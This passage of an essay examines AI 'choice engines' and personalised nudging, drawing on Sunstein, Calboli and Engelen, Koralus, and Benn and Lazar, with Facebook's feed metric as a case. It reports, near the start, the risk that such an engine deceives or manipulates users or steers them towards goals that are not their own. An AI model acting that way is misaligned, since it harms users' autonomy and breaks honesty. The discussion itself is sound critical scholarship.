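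Sunstein acknowledges serious risks. The engine may have biases, including some that no human has and nobody can anticipate. Its operators may be badly informed, or may use what they know about people's biases for profit. The engine may also deceive or manipulate people, so he considers legal safeguards necessary.

These risks are greater when nobody can check what the engine treats as a mistake. An engine that recommends refrigerators can show its arithmetic, and the shopper can object that she plans to move. An engine for feeds would have to estimate how long Marta would want to watch on reflection, with all the difficulties of measuring reflective preferences. If it assumed that everyone watches too much, it would serve the man with the broken leg no better than a fixed reminder does.

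### Serving people's own ends

Calboli and Engelen (2025), in *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy*, consider whether governments could use personalisation to serve citizens' own goals. They call this means paternalism, because the nudger corrects how people pursue their ends without choosing the ends for them. AI might help by identifying what each person wants and choosing the technique that works on her. For example, one worker might respond to a reminder about her pension and another to a default.

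A system can have one kind of knowledge without the other. It might learn that a worker always accepts defaults without learning whether he wants to save. It could then steer him very effectively towards a goal that isn't his. Calboli and Engelen's standard therefore requires more than a high success rate.

They also expect personalised nudges to be less effective in public policy than in business, and mistakes to have graver consequences. The timing of feedback is one plausible reason. A video service finds out within seconds whether someone presses "play" and can adjust its next suggestion, but a pension agency may wait thirty years to find out whether a worker saved enough, and by then he can't choose again.

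Commercial success may also be a poor model because a company such as a shop counts a sale as a success whether or not buying was one of the customer's goals. Calboli and Engelen therefore propose ways for consumers and regulators to respond to private nudging so as to protect people's autonomy and agency.

### Objections to a system that works

Suppose a choice engine passes every test. Long trials show that its users sleep better, regret fewer evenings, and endorse its influence when they learn how it works. It has no hidden sponsor and doesn't deceive anyone. Many of the usual objections, including those about exploitation and reliance on crude averages, would lose their force, but some critics would still object.

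Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Mill also valued choosing because people develop their judgement by using it. Someone who accepts an engine's recommendation for a car may get a better car, but she hasn't weighed the options or worked out what matters to her. After ten years of this, she could still reject the engine's advice but would lack the judgement to know when she should. She would also be easier to exploit if someone with worse motives later took control of the engine.

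The essay cites a study in which high-school students using ChatGPT did 48% better on practice assignments but 17% worse on exams they took without it. For schoolwork, that supports the worry that skills weaken with disuse. Choosing a film or a car is a different skill, and people who save an hour on one decision may put more thought into another.

Researchers can test this part of the objection. They could take the engine away from a random group of long-term users, see how well those users choose without it, and count any loss of judgement as a harm. If the engine passed this test too, the essay's remaining objection would be that the user no longer sets the standard by which her choices count as good. The engine determines which of her wishes are biases, and her wishes gradually come to match its recommendations. Someone who thinks that people should author their own values has reason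 to object to this, however satisfied the users are, while someone who thinks that a good life consists only of good experiences does not.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a dilemma between agency and autonomy. People may lose agency, the ability to act effectively, if modern life gives them more decisions than they can handle. They may lose autonomy, or self-rule, if automated systems frame so many of their decisions that their priorities no longer originate with them. He calls this an "autocomplete for life". He thinks losing either tends to corrode the other. He also fears that nudging by large AI systems would shape how a whole population thinks and stop people from learning independently by trying different things.

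Sunstein defends nudges in general by arguing that choice architecture is inevitable, so it makes no sense to object to it as such. Koralus replies that framing has less influence than popular books suggest, and that one well-known framing effect weakens as people gain experience of trading. Every choice has some setting, but nobody has to design that setting to change what people choose, just as every town has a layout even though many old towns grew without a plan. Koralus adds that even if there is no moral difference between acting and failing to act for an individual, a liberal government has to recognise one because there are many things it may not do.

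A feed is a hard case for this reply, because a company has to put some post first. But it could order posts by date, or by weights the user sets, rather than by predicting what will change the user's behaviour. The need for some order therefore doesn't justify the particular order a company trains its system to produce.

Koralus wants AI systems to support inquiry by asking questions, as Socrates did. At nine o'clock, such a system might ask Marta what she hopes to get from the evening, instead of quietly moving the most tempting clips down. She would then have to form her own view. But the choice of questions can also steer her, and a tired person may not want to discuss her goals before watching a comedy. Koralus accepts that people need help with complexity, so the system would have to judge when a question is worth asking.

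### Who has the right to set the target

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) think critics have focused too much on what these systems do to each person. They define automated influence as the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target interventions that shape their behaviour, as recommenders and online advertising do. An interactional objection is that such a system wrongs an individual, for instance by manipulating her. A structural objection concerns the social arrangements the system creates, such as who holds power and knowledge.

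Individual privacy settings can't fully control what companies infer about people. Suppose a man's music and browsing habits are not sensitive in themselves, but a model trained on other people's data can infer his sexuality from them. He can't prevent this by withholding one fact, because many other combinations of facts support the same inference. He also can't claim sole control over the data, since much of it is about other people. People would therefore have to decide together what companies may learn and how they may use it.

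For Benn and Lazar, the central problem is legitimacy, which concerns whether those who exercise power have the right to do so. Even if the choice engine improved everyone's life, a company would still be deciding what millions of people are likely to see and do without any authority from them, and its good results would not show that it was entitled to that power.

When Facebook staff considered whether an angry reaction should be worth 0 or 0.5 points in the MSI metric, they asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. Brad Parscale, a digital strategist for Donald Trump, thought "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos. He was an interested party, and the company described its aim differently. But he and senior Republicans were able to complain to Facebook's executives in June 2018, and few ordinary users could have got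 such a meeting.

A defender of the company could reply that users consent by staying and can leave if they dislike its rankings. This argument has some force for a film service with several rivals, but less for a social network that all of someone's friends use. Leaving also doesn't protect anyone from the feed's effects on other voters.

If a government set the target, officials could favour posts that help them stay in power. Law can limit what companies do without setting the target, as the Digital Services Act does. Platforms could also involve users directly, for example by giving a representative group good information and time to deliberate about what the feed should reward. But a group drawn from one country would have little authority over users in another, where people may use the service differently.

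Some of these decisions don't need to be made collectively. Ines can reasonably decide for herself how many crime shows to watch, and a platform can give her the means to do so. But one user can't decide for everyone whether a feed should reward political attacks, because the answer affects people who never chose that feed.
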